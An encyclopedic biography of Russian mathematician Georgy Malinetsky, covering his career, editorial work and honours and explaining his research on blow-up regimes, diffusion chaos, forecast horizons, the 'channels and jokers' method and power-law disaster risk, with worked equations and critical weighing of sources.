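# Georgy Malinetsky: a mathematician's path from nonlinear dynamics to social forecasting

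## Education, posts, editorial work and honours

Georgy Gennadievich Malinetsky (born 3 February 1956) is a Russian applied mathematician. He heads the department of mathematical modelling of nonlinear processes at the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics of the Russian Academy of Sciences in Moscow. He joined the institute as a graduate student in 1979. He began with equations for heat and chemical reactions and later applied the same ideas to disasters, universities, and Russia's economy and future. He also edits book series and journals and writes for the general press.

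His field, nonlinear dynamics, is the study of systems whose response is not proportional to the cause, so that small changes can have large effects. A textbook example is an animal population with limited food. If *x* is this year's population as a fraction of the largest possible one, next year's is *r·x*·(1 − *x*), where *r* measures how fast the animals breed. With *r* = 2, the population settles at half its maximum. With *r* = 3.2, it alternates between two values. With *r* = 3.9, it varies without repeating itself, and two populations that start almost equal soon differ widely. Mathematicians call this behaviour chaos, although the rule involves no chance.

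Synergetics is the study of how order arises by itself in systems of many interacting parts. The German physicist Hermann Haken, who worked on lasers, coined the name from the Greek for "acting together". In a laser, for example, atoms that had been emitting light independently begin to emit it in step once they receive enough energy. Malinetsky (2006), in *Воплощение одной мечты* ("A dream realised"), explains that Haken used the word both for an approach to complex systems that acquire properties their parts lack and for a way of working in which specialists from different disciplines have to cooperate. In Russia this cooperation grew into a broad movement that includes philosophers, historians and doctors as well as physicists. Malinetsky reports with pride that Haken, on a visit to Moscow in 2004, remarked that interest in synergetics was moving from Western Europe to Russia. The remark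 also implies that interest was declining in Western Europe.

### From Ufa to two degrees

For Malinetsky's seventieth birthday, his colleague Andrei Podlazov wrote the fullest account of his life, *70 лет Георгию Геннадьевичу Малинецкому* ("Georgy Malinetsky at 70"; Podlazov, 2026). Podlazov works at the same institute and has written papers and a book with him, and Malinetsky sits on the editorial board of the journal that printed the piece. It is a tribute and contains no criticism, but several of its dates can be checked against older sources, and these match.

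Malinetsky was born in Ufa, a city near the Urals, and finished School No. 62 there in 1973. He entered the physics faculty of Moscow State University, graduated with distinction in 1979 and began graduate study at the Keldysh Institute.

The Soviet state created the institute in 1953 to work on strategic problems that needed applied mathematics and computers, which then meant the hydrogen bomb, better nuclear weapons and rockets. Its founder was the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh. In his July newspaper column *Вызов науки* ("The challenge of science"), Malinetsky (2026) calls it an honour to work there and ties the institute to the Soviet atomic and space projects.

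Russia has two research degrees. The candidate of sciences, which follows graduate study and a thesis, corresponds roughly to a PhD. The doctor of sciences is a higher degree, usually earned years later with a larger body of original work, and its nearest Western equivalent is the German habilitation. Malinetsky became a candidate in 1982 and a doctor in 1990. The years are well established, but sources differ on the thesis titles. Podlazov gives the first as "Local dissipative structures in certain nonlinear media" and the second as "Chaotic regimes and new types of dissipative structures in systems of the 'reaction–diffusion' type". The author's note at the end of Malinetsky's 2006 article gives "Nonstationary dissipative structures in nonlinear media" and "Diffusion chaos and new types of ordering in nonlinear media".

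Podlazov's versions are probably closer to the wording on the title pages, since the 2006 note also gets the name of Malinetsky's textbook wrong. The subject is the same either way. A dissipative structure is a pattern sustained by a constant flow of energy or matter through a system. A reaction–diffusion system is a set of equations for quantities, such as heat or chemicals, that react locally and spread through space.

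### Samarskii and Kurdyumov

Alexander Samarskii and Sergei Kurdyumov (1928–2004) supervised Malinetsky's first research. Samarskii, a full member of the Academy, had led the institute's department of mathematical physics from the beginning. Kurdyumov had joined that department as a young physicist and directed the institute from 1989 to 1999. The bibliography in *Malinetskii, Georgii Gennad'evich*, an entry in the Russian mathematical publications database Math-Net.Ru, lists eight papers that Malinetsky published with both teachers between 1980 and 1986. The first two came out a year after he graduated.

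Malinetsky has written more about Kurdyumov than about Samarskii, so Kurdyumov's influence is easier to trace. His 2006 article on Kurdyumov, which grew out of a talk at a memorial conference in Tver, is a pupil's homage. It is therefore a biased source on Kurdyumov but good evidence of what Malinetsky values.

Malinetsky starts from the weapons projects. He argues that large national projects never fit inside one discipline. Physicists, chemists, engineers and managers have to work together, and they need a common language to settle what matters and what they can neglect. Mathematical models provide that language, and running them on a computer lets planners, as he puts it, peek at the answer before they act. Soviet mathematicians called this practice the computational experiment, a term Malinetsky used in the title of his textbook. He writes that if the practice had been fully introduced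 into science, industry and administration, the country might have avoided "the geopolitical catastrophe", presumably the end of the Soviet Union. He gives no argument for this, but the claim shows how much he expected of modelling long before most of his public forecasts.

Kurdyumov's other lesson came from the theory of blow-up regimes, solutions that grow to infinity in a finite time, which he had developed with his pupils. In this theory, the properties of a nonlinear medium determine how many kinds of structure it can support and what shapes they take. Kurdyumov called this fixed set the spectrum of structures. Getting a more complicated structure therefore requires changing the medium, because adding energy does not help.

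Kurdyumov applied this to science policy. He regarded discoveries and schools of research as structures that grow on a scientific medium, and book series and conferences as ways to alter that medium. A mathematician can derive the dependence on the medium from the equations, but for a community of scientists it is an analogy, and the article gives no equation for such a community. Malinetsky still adopted this style of reasoning and once acted on it by building the book series that Kurdyumov wanted.

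He also warns that philosophical generalisation easily loses touch with science and with the limits within which it is valid, so he approves of a book by Kurdyumov and the philosopher Elena Knyazeva that stays close to the theory of blow-up regimes. Nine years later, in *Image of the teacher. Ten years afterward*, Malinetsky (2015) returned to Kurdyumov's main ideas, traced their development in the decade since his death and listed open problems in synergetics. The article's keywords include risk management, by then one of Malinetsky's main subjects.

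### Posts and teaching

In March 2006, according to the note attached to his article, Malinetsky was deputy director of the Keldysh Institute and a professor in the applied mathematics department of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. *Malinetskii G.G*, Bauman Moscow State Technical University's undated profile of him as a journal author, specifies that he was deputy director for scientific work. No reliable source gives the year he took up the post or the year he left it, and Podlazov's birthday tribute, surprisingly, does not mention the post.

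*Malinetskii George G*, a later profile in Izvestiya VUZ. Applied Nonlinear Dynamics, lists him only as head of department. This profile is undated too, but it mentions his 2013 book *Space of Synergetics*, so he had probably given up the deputy directorship by the time the profile was written. It is also unclear when he became head of department. Kurdyumov had led a department that worked on forecasts for Russian higher education, and Malinetsky seems to have taken it over.

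The biographical pages also call Malinetsky a professor without a date or further explanation. In Russia, "professor" can mean a university post or an academic title held for life. The 2006 note is the earliest dated evidence of his professorship.

His teaching goes back further than that. The exercises Malinetsky (1995) collected in *Problems on Nonlinear Dynamics* had been used in courses for several years before the institute printed them. In the mid-1990s Kurdyumov, who headed the applied mathematics department at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, initiated a course there in the mathematical foundations of synergetics, and Malinetsky's textbook is part of that course. Malinetsky later organised and ran a specialisation in nonlinear processes there. The journal's profile also lists professorships at Bauman Moscow State Technical University and the Peoples' Friendship University,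 again without dates. *Образовательный вызов России* ("Russia's educational challenge"), an article on Russian schooling by Malinetsky and Novikova (2022), gives Moscow University for the Humanities as his second affiliation.

### Book series, journals and societies

From about 2000 Kurdyumov worried that synergetics would die out in Russia along with much of the country's research. He tried to set up a department of synergetics at Moscow State University and a journal for interdisciplinary problems, and he put several hundred works online. He also wanted a Russian counterpart to the series that Haken edited for the German publisher Springer. Before any volume existed, he was telling people around the institute that there would be a hundred. He sent prospective authors to Malinetsky, who had to explain that the series was still a long way off.

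The publisher was URSS, a Moscow house that a group of physics graduates had founded in the early 1990s to translate Soviet textbooks into Spanish. The first volume of "Synergetics: From Past to Future" was a book by Malinetsky and his colleague Alexei Potapov. By early 2006 the series had 25 titles, with a combined print run of about 50,000. Malinetsky noted that this was tiny compared with Soviet popular science magazines, which had sold in the hundreds of thousands or millions, but that the leading Russian journal of the field printed only 200 copies.

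As the list of those 25 books shows, the series served to reprint or translate the founders of the subject, above all Haken and the Belgian chemist Ilya Prigogine, whose books made up more than 10,000 of the copies. It also included Vladimir Arnold on catastrophe theory, Roger Penrose on computers and the mind, Russian textbooks, a book on medical diagnosis and another on the stretching of hot metals. Malinetsky chaired the editorial board, wrote or co-wrote three of the volumes and edited a fourth, *The Future of Russia in the Mirror of Synergetics*. That volume also belonged to a sister series, "Future Russia", whose board he also chairs. Podlazov now counts more than 150 books in the two series.

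The emblem of the synergetics series is a three-headed dragon. In one of Malinetsky's interpretations, the first head represents the search in the far future for ideas that could change science as a whole, and the second represents the ordinary research of the day. The third represents what he calls "heavy" problems: world development, strategic forecasts for countries and regions, and the risk of disasters and social upheaval. His own work moved steadily towards these problems.

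URSS, for which he edits, has also been his main publisher, issuing twelve of the 23 books in Podlazov's bibliography. The length of the list is good evidence that he works hard and has readers, but weaker evidence of what independent specialists think of the books.

His editorial work has broadened with his interests. He is editor-in-chief of *Artificial Intelligence: Theory and Practice* and chairs the editorial council of a journal of integrative cultural studies. He sits on the boards of *Applied Nonlinear Dynamics*, the field's Russian journal, *Information Wars*, *Economic Strategies*, *Economics of Science* and the almanac *History and Mathematics*. According to Podlazov, he co-founded the Nanotechnology Society of Russia and is now its vice-president. The journal's profile also lists him as a member of the Academy of Military Science and the Izborsk Club, a circle of conservative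 Russian intellectuals. He writes regularly for the nationalist newspaper *Zavtra*, where his *Зеркало реальности* ("The mirror of reality"; Malinetsky, 2026) discusses the place of mathematics in the age of AI.

### Prizes

Malinetsky won the Lenin Komsomol Prize for science and technology in 1985, the year he turned 29. The prize, named after the youth league of the Soviet Communist Party, went to young researchers. Podlazov gives the field of the award but does not say which work it was for. Nearly everything Malinetsky had published in journals by then concerned patterns in heated or reacting media, so the prize was very likely for that research.

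The Russian government gave him its prize in education in 2002. The reason is again missing from the biographical sources. It may well have been for the mathematical models of the Russian education system that he and his colleagues had been building since 1995, or for his teaching and textbooks on nonlinear dynamics over the same years.

The third award, the Makarius Prize of 2018, is better documented. It commemorates the nineteenth-century churchman and historian Metropolitan Makarius (Bulgakov), and that year the foundation behind it honoured the natural sciences for the first time in a century. Podlazov reports that Malinetsky won it in the category for research in the natural and exact sciences "of high public and civic significance", but omits that it was a third prize shared by a team of three. Both details come from the list of winners in Orthodoxia News Agency's *Святейший Патриарх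 Кирилл возглавил церемонию вручения Макариевских премий в области естественных наук* (2018), a report of the ceremony at which Patriarch Kirill presented the awards. The economist Vladimir Ivanov, a deputy to the president of the Academy, led the team, and the philosopher Vyacheslav Stepin was its third member. Another team also took a third prize in the same category.

Both partners were Malinetsky's allies. Ivanov wrote a book with him on a strategy for Russia in the twenty-first century. Stepin had argued years earlier that synergetics would be central to the scientific picture of the world, a prediction Malinetsky quoted with approval in 2006.

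### Counting the publications

Estimates of his output differ widely. Bauman University's profile lists 400 publications, including six monographs. The profile in *Applied Nonlinear Dynamics* gives about 700 scientific publications and about 100 popular articles and books. Podlazov writes of about 1,000 scientific works and more than 150 popular and journalistic ones. The difference is partly due to time, since the lowest figure dates from his years as deputy director and the highest from the end of 2025. The writers must also have counted differently, but none of them explains how.

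A thousand scientific works since 1980 would average more than twenty a year. Math-Net.Ru, which covers a selection of Russian journals and few books, lists 124 scientific articles under his name, fewer than three a year. About half are the Keldysh Institute's own preprints, some of which later appeared in journals as well, so the total includes some work twice.

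## Research on patterns and chaos

Malinetsky's first papers, from 1980, deal with materials that produce more heat as they get hotter. His teachers had been studying such materials for years. Their central idea, blow-up, can be explained in a few lines of calculus.

### Blow-up

Suppose that a temperature *u* grows at the rate du/dt = u^β, where u^β means *u* to the power β. If β = 1, the growth is exponential: *u* doubles at regular intervals and is finite at every moment. If β is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and even infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. To find that time, divide both sides by u^β and integrate. With u₀ as the starting value, this gives

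u^(1−β) = u₀^(1−β) − (β − 1)t.

Since 1 − β is negative, the left side falls to zero as *u* goes to infinity. This happens at the time

T = u₀^(1−β)/(β − 1).

For β = 2 and u₀ = 1, the blow-up time is 1 and the solution is u = 1/(1 − t). It reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 4 at t = 0.75 and 8 at t = 0.875. Starting from u₀ = 2 halves the blow-up time to 0.5. If heat cannot move, each point of the material therefore has its own blow-up time, and the hottest point blows up first. No real temperature becomes infinite, because the fuel runs out or the law for the heat source stops holding, so the equation describes only the approach to blow-up.

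When heat can move, the equation in one dimension becomes

∂u/∂t = ∂/∂x(u^σ ∂u/∂x) + u^β.

The term with σ describes conduction. For positive σ, hot material conducts better than cold, and material at zero temperature does not conduct at all, so heat advances into it behind a sharp front. The term u^β is the heat source. *Structures and waves in a nonlinear heat-conducting medium* (Dimova, Dimova and Vasileva, 2013), a survey of Bulgarian work on the subject, gives exponents for real processes, such as σ = 2.5 and β up to 5.2 for thermonuclear burning in a plasma.

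A rough estimate shows what the competition between conduction and source leads to. In a hot region of width L, conduction changes the temperature at a rate of about u^(σ+1)/L², while the source raises it at the rate u^β. The two balance when L² is about u^(σ+1−β). As *u* grows, the region therefore widens if β is less than σ + 1, keeps its width if they are equal, and shrinks if β is greater. Self-similar solutions, which keep their shape while their height and width change, follow the same rule exactly. For σ = 2 they behave as follows:

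| β | Width after the peak temperature has risen 100-fold | Where the temperature becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | about 4 times the original | everywhere |
| 3 | unchanged | throughout a fixed region |
| 3.6 | about a quarter of the original | at a single point |

When β = σ + 1, the hot region has a fixed length of 2π√(σ+1)/σ, or about 5.4 for σ = 2. The temperature inside it grows without bound, while the material just outside stays completely cold until blow-up. Mathematicians still use this division for other heat equations. For example, *Blow-up for weakly superlinear heat equations and blow-up controllability* (2026) distinguishes global, regional and single-point blow-up.

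Most of this theory is older than Malinetsky's career. As Dimova and colleagues recount, Samarskii and I. M. Sobol discovered in a 1963 computation that heat can stay confined while the temperature at the boundary blows up. Kurdyumov posed the problem for a medium with its own heat source in 1974. He, Samarskii and two colleagues published the fixed length in 1976, when Malinetsky was still a student. Malinetsky also did not co-write the school's main book on blow-up, which Samarskii, Galaktionov, Kurdyumov and Mikhailov published in 1987. Current research, such as *Peaking self-similar solutions and continuation after blow-up for a quasilinear Hardy-Hénon equation* (2026), still cites the book.

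Malinetsky contributed to the work on the case where β is greater than σ + 1. The same medium can then support several structures, which make up Kurdyumov's spectrum of structures. Some have more than one peak, and all the peaks of a structure reach infinity at the same time. Computing a structure requires a good first guess, and in 1980 Kurdyumov, E. S. Kurkina, Malinetsky and Samarskii found a way to make one. They assumed that near its centre the structure differs only slightly from a uniform state, solved the much simpler linear equation that results, and joined the solution to the known form far from the centre.

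The Bulgarian team adopted and tested this method. They found that the assumption of small differences fails when β is just above σ + 1, although the guess still has the right number of ups and downs. The same linear analysis led to a conjecture about how many structures exist, but its count was one too high in one dimension. For σ = 2 and β = 3.6, the conjecture implies five structures, while a more careful analysis by Kurkina and Kurdyumov in 2004 gives four. At β = 3.2, the number rises to ten.

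The structures with several peaks are fragile. A medium that starts very close to one keeps the pattern until shortly before blow-up, when it can break down into one or more simple peaks. In computations for media with two interacting components, Dimova and colleagues found that such patterns lasted at least 99.3% of the time to blow-up. The simplest structure is much sturdier, and many different starting states develop towards it.

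### The Kuramoto–Tsuzuki equation

In other reaction–diffusion systems the concentrations oscillate instead of exploding. Some chemical mixtures, for instance, change colour back and forth for hours. Near the threshold where a steady state gives way to oscillation, very different mixtures obey the same equation. The Japanese physicists Yoshiki Kuramoto and Toshio Tsuzuki derived it in the mid-1970s, and it is a form of what physicists call the complex Ginzburg–Landau equation:

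∂W/∂t = W + (1 + ic₁) ∂²W/∂r² − (1 + ic₂)|W|²W.

Here *W* is a complex number at each point *r* of the medium. Its size gives the strength of the oscillation there, and its angle gives the phase, or how far the cycle has advanced. The term *W* makes weak oscillations grow. The second-derivative term couples each point to its neighbours. Its real part evens out differences, and c₁ lets differences in strength shift the phase. The last term stops the growth, and c₂ makes the frequency depend on the strength.

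Diffusion usually smooths things out, but here it can upset an oscillation that is uniform across the medium. A small ripple with wavenumber *q* (the larger *q*, the shorter the wave) grows if

q²(1 + c₁²) < −2(1 + c₁c₂).

Malinetsky and his colleagues studied the values c₁ = 7 and c₂ = −6 in detail. The condition is then 50q² < 82, so a ripple of the form cos *r* grows while the shorter ripple cos 2*r* dies away. The growing ripple can lead to irregular motion called diffusion-induced chaos, which Kuramoto had described in the 1970s. *Diffusion-induced chaos in nonlinear dissipative systems* (Akhromeeva, Kurdyumov and colleagues, 1984), which Malinetsky co-wrote, examined this behaviour, and the group then built a series of increasingly simple models of it.

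Malinetsky and Faller (2014), in *Analysis of bifurcations in double-mode approximation for Kuramoto–Tsuzuki system*, go down this ladder step by step. They take a short stretch of medium of length *l* with sealed ends and keep only the two longest waves:

W ≈ A(t) + B(t) cos(kr), with k = π/l.

*A* and *B* are complex, so this leaves four real unknowns. Shifting every phase by the same angle does not change the equation, so only the difference between the phases of *A* and *B* matters. The equation for infinitely many points thus reduces to three ordinary differential equations for the squared sizes of *A* and *B* and their phase difference.

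The next step is to record the two sizes each time the phase variable completes a full turn. Each recorded pair determines the next one. Between two recordings, any small volume of possible states shrinks more than 800-fold, and the recorded points end up almost exactly on a line. A single number then determines the next, as in the animal population model.

In the computer runs with c₂ = −6 and k = 1, the graph linking each number to the next is at first a parabola, as in the population model. As c₁ increases, the period of the oscillation doubles repeatedly until chaos sets in. Then the graph develops a sharp point. Chaos now appears and disappears repeatedly, and a small part of the diagram, magnified about ten times, resembles the whole. Malinetsky had studied this "cascade of cascades" in 1987 with I. B. Bokolishvili, in maps with a sharp peak. In the three equations, he and Faller could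 follow the repetition through only a few levels because numerical precision was limited.

At c₁ = 6.5 the graph is steep everywhere, and the chaos survives small changes in the parameters. Between about 9.11 and 9.25, chaos coexists with a steady state, and the starting conditions determine which one the system reaches. Above 9.25 the chaos disappears.

### How far the simple models hold

Podlazov considers this ladder fundamentally different from the one for convection, the circulation of a fluid heated from below. The best-known simple model of convection is the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz's system of three equations, a standard example of chaos. According to Podlazov, such models produce "false chaos" and do not predict the behaviour of the full fluid equations. For reaction–diffusion systems, he writes, computation and asymptotic analysis showed that the simple models predict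 the main features of the full equation's behaviour.

Independent work supports the claim about convection, with qualifications. In *Order and disorder in two- and three-dimensional Bénard convection*, Curry and colleagues (1984) started from Lorenz's three equations and progressively added detail. In two dimensions, the chaos first increased irregularly and then dropped abruptly, and no strong chaos remained at high resolution. In three dimensions, they found chaos. Zienicke and colleagues (1998) point out that Curry's team had imposed special symmetries to save computing time, which may have suppressed chaos. Later calculations without those symmetries, for a fluid that sticks to the top and bottom plates, produced chaos in two dimensions as well. Convection can therefore be chaotic, but Lorenz's equations are a poor guide to two-dimensional convection in Curry's setting.

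Two waves may be enough to describe a reaction–diffusion system because diffusion damps short waves strongly. In the example above, cos *r* is the only ripple that grows. In a medium ten times as long, however, twelve ripples grow, and a two-wave model leaves most of them out. Glyzin (2013), in *Размерностные характеристики диффузионного хаоса* ("Dimensional characteristics of diffusion chaos"), found in extensive computations that the number of dimensions needed to describe the chaos rises as diffusion weakens. Weakening diffusion has the same effect as enlarging the medium. Malinetsky and Faller restrict their two-wave model to small regions. Their paper also compares the three equations with the one-dimensional maps but not with the full equation, so it supports only the link between the three equations and the maps.

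Akhromeeva, Kurdyumov, Malinetsky and Samarskii gathered their work on these subjects in a 544-page monograph, *Nonstationary Structures and Diffusion Chaos* (1992). Kashchenko still cites it in *The simplest critical cases in the dynamics of nonlinear systems* (2018), but he has written several papers with Malinetsky, so the Bulgarian team's work is better evidence of the book's usefulness. In the monograph, the four explained why spiral structures in a burning medium would be hard to compute, and doubted that the linear method would work for them. The Bulgarians made it work and computed spirals with one, two and three arms for β less than σ + 1. For β greater than σ + 1, the problem was still open in 2013.

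### Lasers, microwaves and the heart

The applications are less well documented than the mathematics. The best documented is the laser heating of metals. A metal heated in air oxidises, the oxide can absorb more light than the bare metal, and the extra heat speeds up the oxidation. This feedback makes the surface a natural place to look for dissipative structures. Math-Net.Ru lists a 1985 paper on a model of the process, which Malinetsky wrote with Akhromeeva, his two teachers and the laser physicists F. V. Bunkin and N. A. Kirichenko. Podlazov reports that the theory predicted patterns confined to part of the surface. He says experiments with low-power lasers then revealed the predicted effects, but he does not name the experiments.

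Microwave breakdown involves a similar feedback. A strong microwave beam in thin air accelerates free electrons, which knock more electrons out of the air molecules until the gas conducts. Podlazov writes that Malinetsky and his colleagues used this process to explain several effects observed in the upper atmosphere, but does not name them. Math-Net.Ru lists no paper by Malinetsky on the subject, although its coverage is patchy.

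The most ambitious claim concerns the heart. A wave of electrical excitation normally sweeps across the heart muscle and dies out. If it curls into a rotating spiral, it keeps re-exciting the muscle and disturbs the heartbeat. Podlazov says that the group predicted chaotic spiral waves and oscillations with two independent frequencies, that experimenters later found them, and that they play an important part in arrhythmia. The prediction about spiral waves must concern their chaotic form, since the biophysicist Valentin Krinsky was already linking rotating waves to fibrillation in the 1960s.

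Vanag (2004) reviewed patterns, including several kinds of spirals, in an oscillating reaction inside tiny water droplets dispersed in oil, and reported that theory explained all the experimental results and simulations reproduced them. This is strong evidence that reaction–diffusion equations describe real media, but it does not test Malinetsky's predictions about lasers, the atmosphere or the heart. Independent confirmation of those predictions is hard to find.

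### From equations to data

Malinetsky knew the equations in all this work, but a doctor with a heart trace or a geophysicist with a record of tremors has only a series of measurements. They can begin by estimating how many variables could have produced the series. The estimate depends on the dimension of the attractor, the set of states that a system settles into. A steady state is a point, with dimension 0, and a regular oscillation is a closed curve, with dimension 1. Chaos typically produces a strange attractor, whose dimension need not be a whole number.

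Malinetsky and Potapov published a paper on calculating this dimension in 1988. The standard method at the time grouped successive measurements into short lists, treated each list as a point in space, and counted the pairs of points closer together than some distance ε. Halving ε roughly halves the number of pairs if the points lie on a curve and quarters it if they lie on a surface. In general the number varies as ε^D, where D is the estimated dimension. The analyst repeats the count with longer lists until D stops rising. A low final value suggests that a model with a few variables might be enough.

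The method needs a lot of data. A thousand measurements give about 500,000 pairs. Following the count while ε shrinks tenfold requires at least 10^D pairs at the start, so the estimate of D cannot exceed about 5.7 even if the true dimension is far higher. Noise makes the estimate even less reliable. Podlazov credits Malinetsky with efficient algorithms for measuring chaos from observations and says they were used in geophysics, fluid dynamics and medical diagnosis, but he gives no results. In 1991 Malinetsky, Potapov and V. G. Priymak asked whether an attractor of finite dimension could describe the turbulent flow of a viscous fluid.

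Malinetsky also applied these ideas to neural networks. In 1992 he and Eugene Izhikevich, later known for a widely used model of the neuron, published a paper on the possible role of chaos in neural systems. A network that stores patterns can settle into a mixture of several of them, called a false memory. Chaotic elements could keep the network from settling until it reaches a stored pattern. Podlazov says that recognition networks with chaotic elements, which Malinetsky helped to develop, sharply reduce both false recognition and false memory, but he gives no error rates.

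The 1994 paper, with I. A. Kostylev and Potapov, concerns order parameters in a Hopfield network. In synergetics, order parameters are the few quantities that govern all the others. A Hopfield network consists of many units, each in the state +1 or −1, and stores patterns in the strengths of their connections. The natural order parameters are the overlaps, which measure how closely the network's state matches each stored pattern. An overlap is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 when the state and the pattern are unrelated. In the standard model, each unit's input can be closely approximated by multiplying the unit's value in each pattern by that pattern's overlap and adding the results. In a network of 1,000 units with three stored patterns, the three overlaps are therefore enough to work out every unit's next state.

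## Limits of prediction and the first models of society

By the early 1990s Malinetsky had methods for estimating how many variables underlie a series of measurements. Forecasters also need to know how far ahead they can predict, and for a chaotic system a short calculation gives this limit.

### The forecast horizon

Two nearly identical states of a chaotic system move apart exponentially. If the starting data contain an error δ and errors grow at the rate λ, the error after a time *t* is about δe^(λt). A forecast remains useful until the error reaches some tolerated size Δ. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for *T* gives the forecast horizon:

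T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

With λ = 0.5 per day, δ = 0.001 and Δ = 1, the horizon is 2 × ln 1000, or about 14 days. Making the data ten times more accurate would add 2 × ln 10, or less than 5 days. Doubling the horizon would require data a thousand times more accurate.

An observer can estimate λ without knowing the equations. In a long record, the system sometimes returns close to an earlier state. The observer treats what followed each time as a path and a slightly disturbed copy of it, and measures how fast the two separate.

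At the end of 2000 Malinetsky explained this limit to the Presidium of the Russian Academy of Sciences, the Academy's governing body, using a toy pendulum. The published version, *Nonlinear Dynamics and the Problems of Prediction* (Malinetsky and Kurdyumov, 2001), states that a simple model can predict the positions of the pendulum's small balls five swings ahead but not sixty. About one start in twenty leads to regular motion, which is perfectly predictable. The paper puts the prediction horizon at three weeks at most for the weather and at a month for the ocean.

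### Channels and jokers

The prediction horizon is an average, and some states of a system are much more predictable than others. Malinetsky and Potapov based a method on this difference because they saw no other way to overcome a shortage of data. A forecaster without equations for the system can find past states that resemble the present one and fit a linear rule to what happened next. In *Channels and Jokers*, Malinetsky and Potapov (1998) estimated that the relative error of such a forecast is about N^(−2/d), where *N* is the number of past measurements and *d* is the dimension of the attractor. A thousand measurements therefore give an error of 0.1% in two dimensions, 1% in three, 6% in five and 25% in ten.

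They had nevertheless heard of neural networks that forecast financial markets, where the estimate left little hope of prediction. The evidence was thin because successful traders kept their methods secret, so the two relied on newspaper notes and private conversations. They suggested that a neural network might succeed because it starts by forming weighted sums of its inputs, which can condense many variables into a few. If a few such combinations are enough in one part of the system's range, the network may find them there.

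Malinetsky and Potapov called a region of this kind a channel. If *x* is the full state and *u* stands for the few important combinations, then inside a channel

u(t+1) = g(u(t)) + γh(x(t)),

where γ is a small number. Dropping the last term leaves a forecast that needs only *u*. The dropped term also causes an error of its own, which better measurements of *u* cannot remove.

Outside the channel, *u* no longer determines what happens next. A joker is a region where the next state is random in the simple model, and the system may move to almost any state. The name comes from the playing card that can replace any other. The full system may still obey exact laws there, in which case the randomness represents the variables that the model leaves out.

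Malinetsky and Potapov tried the idea on an artificial system of eight variables. Two of the variables evolved independently of the other six when one of the pair was positive, and interacted with them when it was negative. From a short record of that one variable, Malinetsky and Potapov marked the points where linear forecasts worked well. These points filled the channel, the region where the pair evolved independently. The result depended on describing each state by two successive measurements; with six, the test almost failed to find the channel. They knew the right description in advance here, and left open the problem of how to find it in general.

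In the Presidium paper, Malinetsky and Kurdyumov illustrate a joker with a failing bank. Its owner may declare bankruptcy, flee with the remaining cash or hold a lavish presentation to attract clients. Each choice has a probability and moves the bank to a different state. The paper gives the probabilities only as symbols, p₁, p₂ and p₃, although any forecast for the bank would depend on their values.

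Malinetsky and Potapov had already suggested that the history of a society might be a series of channels, or periods of steady development, and jokers, such as revolutions. They added that a channel could be a typical situation with its most likely consequences, without a mathematical model. This makes the idea easy to apply but hard to refute, because a forecaster who does not say beforehand where a channel ends can attribute every success to a channel and every failure to a joker.

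### A test on a food chain

Known equations allow a stricter test. The Rosenzweig–MacArthur model describes prey, predators and top predators that eat the predators. With *x*, *y* and *z* for the three populations in suitable units, one standard form is

ζ dx/dt = x(1 − x − y/(b₁ + x))

dy/dt = y(x/(b₁ + x) − d₁ − z/(b₂ + y))

dz/dt = εz(y/(b₂ + y) − d₂).

Here d₁ and d₂ are death rates, and b₁ and b₂ determine how quickly the predators become full. When ζ and ε are small, the prey population changes fast and the top predator population changes slowly.

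When b₁ = 0.3 and there are few enough predators, the prey soon settle at a level that depends only on *y*. This level is 0.7 when *y* is 0.3 and 0.5 when *y* is 0.4. Two variables, *y* and *z*, are then enough to describe the system. Once *y* passes about 0.42, no such level exists and the prey population collapses.

Zulpukarov, Malinetsky and Podlazov (2006), in *The Rosenzweig–Macarthur system analysis as an example of the channels and jokers*, applied the method to one chaotic regime of this model, with the three species on very different timescales. Zulpukarov and Malinetsky (2006), in *Shilnikov's chaos in the Rosenzweig–Macarthur system*, examined another of the ways chaos can arise in the same equations. *Using the channels and jokers method for the Rosenzweig–Macarthur system dynamics description* (2007), the journal version of the first study, sets out the procedure. The three researchers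 used the small parameters to locate the channels and jokers, then calculated each kind of region with a different algorithm. They report that the method describes the model's behaviour well, both qualitatively and quantitatively.

A computer can also solve the three equations directly, so the method is not necessary for following the populations. The method adds a shorter description that shows which variables matter at each stage and where statistics can replace detailed calculation. But the test started from the equations, so it does not show that anyone could find the channels in field data.

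In 2008 Malinetsky and the same colleagues took on a harder problem, in which they observed only one variable of a known three-variable system that produces rare, huge spikes. They treated the growth and decay of a spike as channels and the irregular motion between spikes as a joker. They tried to reproduce how often spikes of each size occur and how long the gaps between them last, but not to predict the next spike.

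### Rare disasters

The spikes served as a simplified model of catastrophes such as accidents on oil platforms. Malinetsky had been working on disasters since the 1990s. According to Podlazov, Malinetsky started and led a large project to build a theory of risk management on nonlinear dynamics. The resulting book, *Risk Management: Risk, Sustainable Development, Synergetics* (2000), has 30 authors. In an article of the same year, Malinetsky and two of them, Yuri Vorobyov and Nikolai Makhutov, called a theory of risk and safety one of the supreme tasks of science. They wrote that both Russia's way out of its crisis and success in "designing the future" depended on it. The phrase is Malinetsky's name for using models to choose a possible future and work towards it.

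The usual way to judge a risky project is to multiply each possible gain or loss by its probability and add the results. Malinetsky and Kurdyumov recall an eighteenth-century game in which this fails. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2 ducats if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. The average winnings should be ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + …, or 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which grows without limit. Over a thousand games the average is typically about 10 ducats, and over a million about 20. It tends to rise as more games are played because longer runs include rarer and larger wins.

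In this game, doubling the sum halves the chance of winning at least that much. Mathematicians call this a power law. Human height instead follows the normal distribution, in which large deviations are far rarer. About one person in 740 exceeds the average by more than three standard deviations, but only one in a billion by more than six. Malinetsky and Kurdyumov plot American deaths from tornadoes, floods, hurricanes and earthquakes in the twentieth century and find that they roughly follow power laws. Real death tolls have an upper limit, so a true average exists, but the average from a few decades of records may be far from it.

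They blame the normal distribution for estimates that a nuclear power station would have one accident in ten million years. As another example, Malinetsky told the Presidium that designers of oil platforms in the North Sea and the Gulf of Mexico had expected one breakdown in 20 million years, yet 15 platforms had suffered serious accidents. At the designers' rate, a thousand platforms working for 30 years would have had only 0.0015 accidents between them. The estimate was clearly wrong, but the distribution may not be the reason. Valery Subbotin, one of the academicians present, pointed out that the design of the Chernobyl reactor was faulty. A calculation that overlooks a design fault will be too optimistic whatever distribution it uses.

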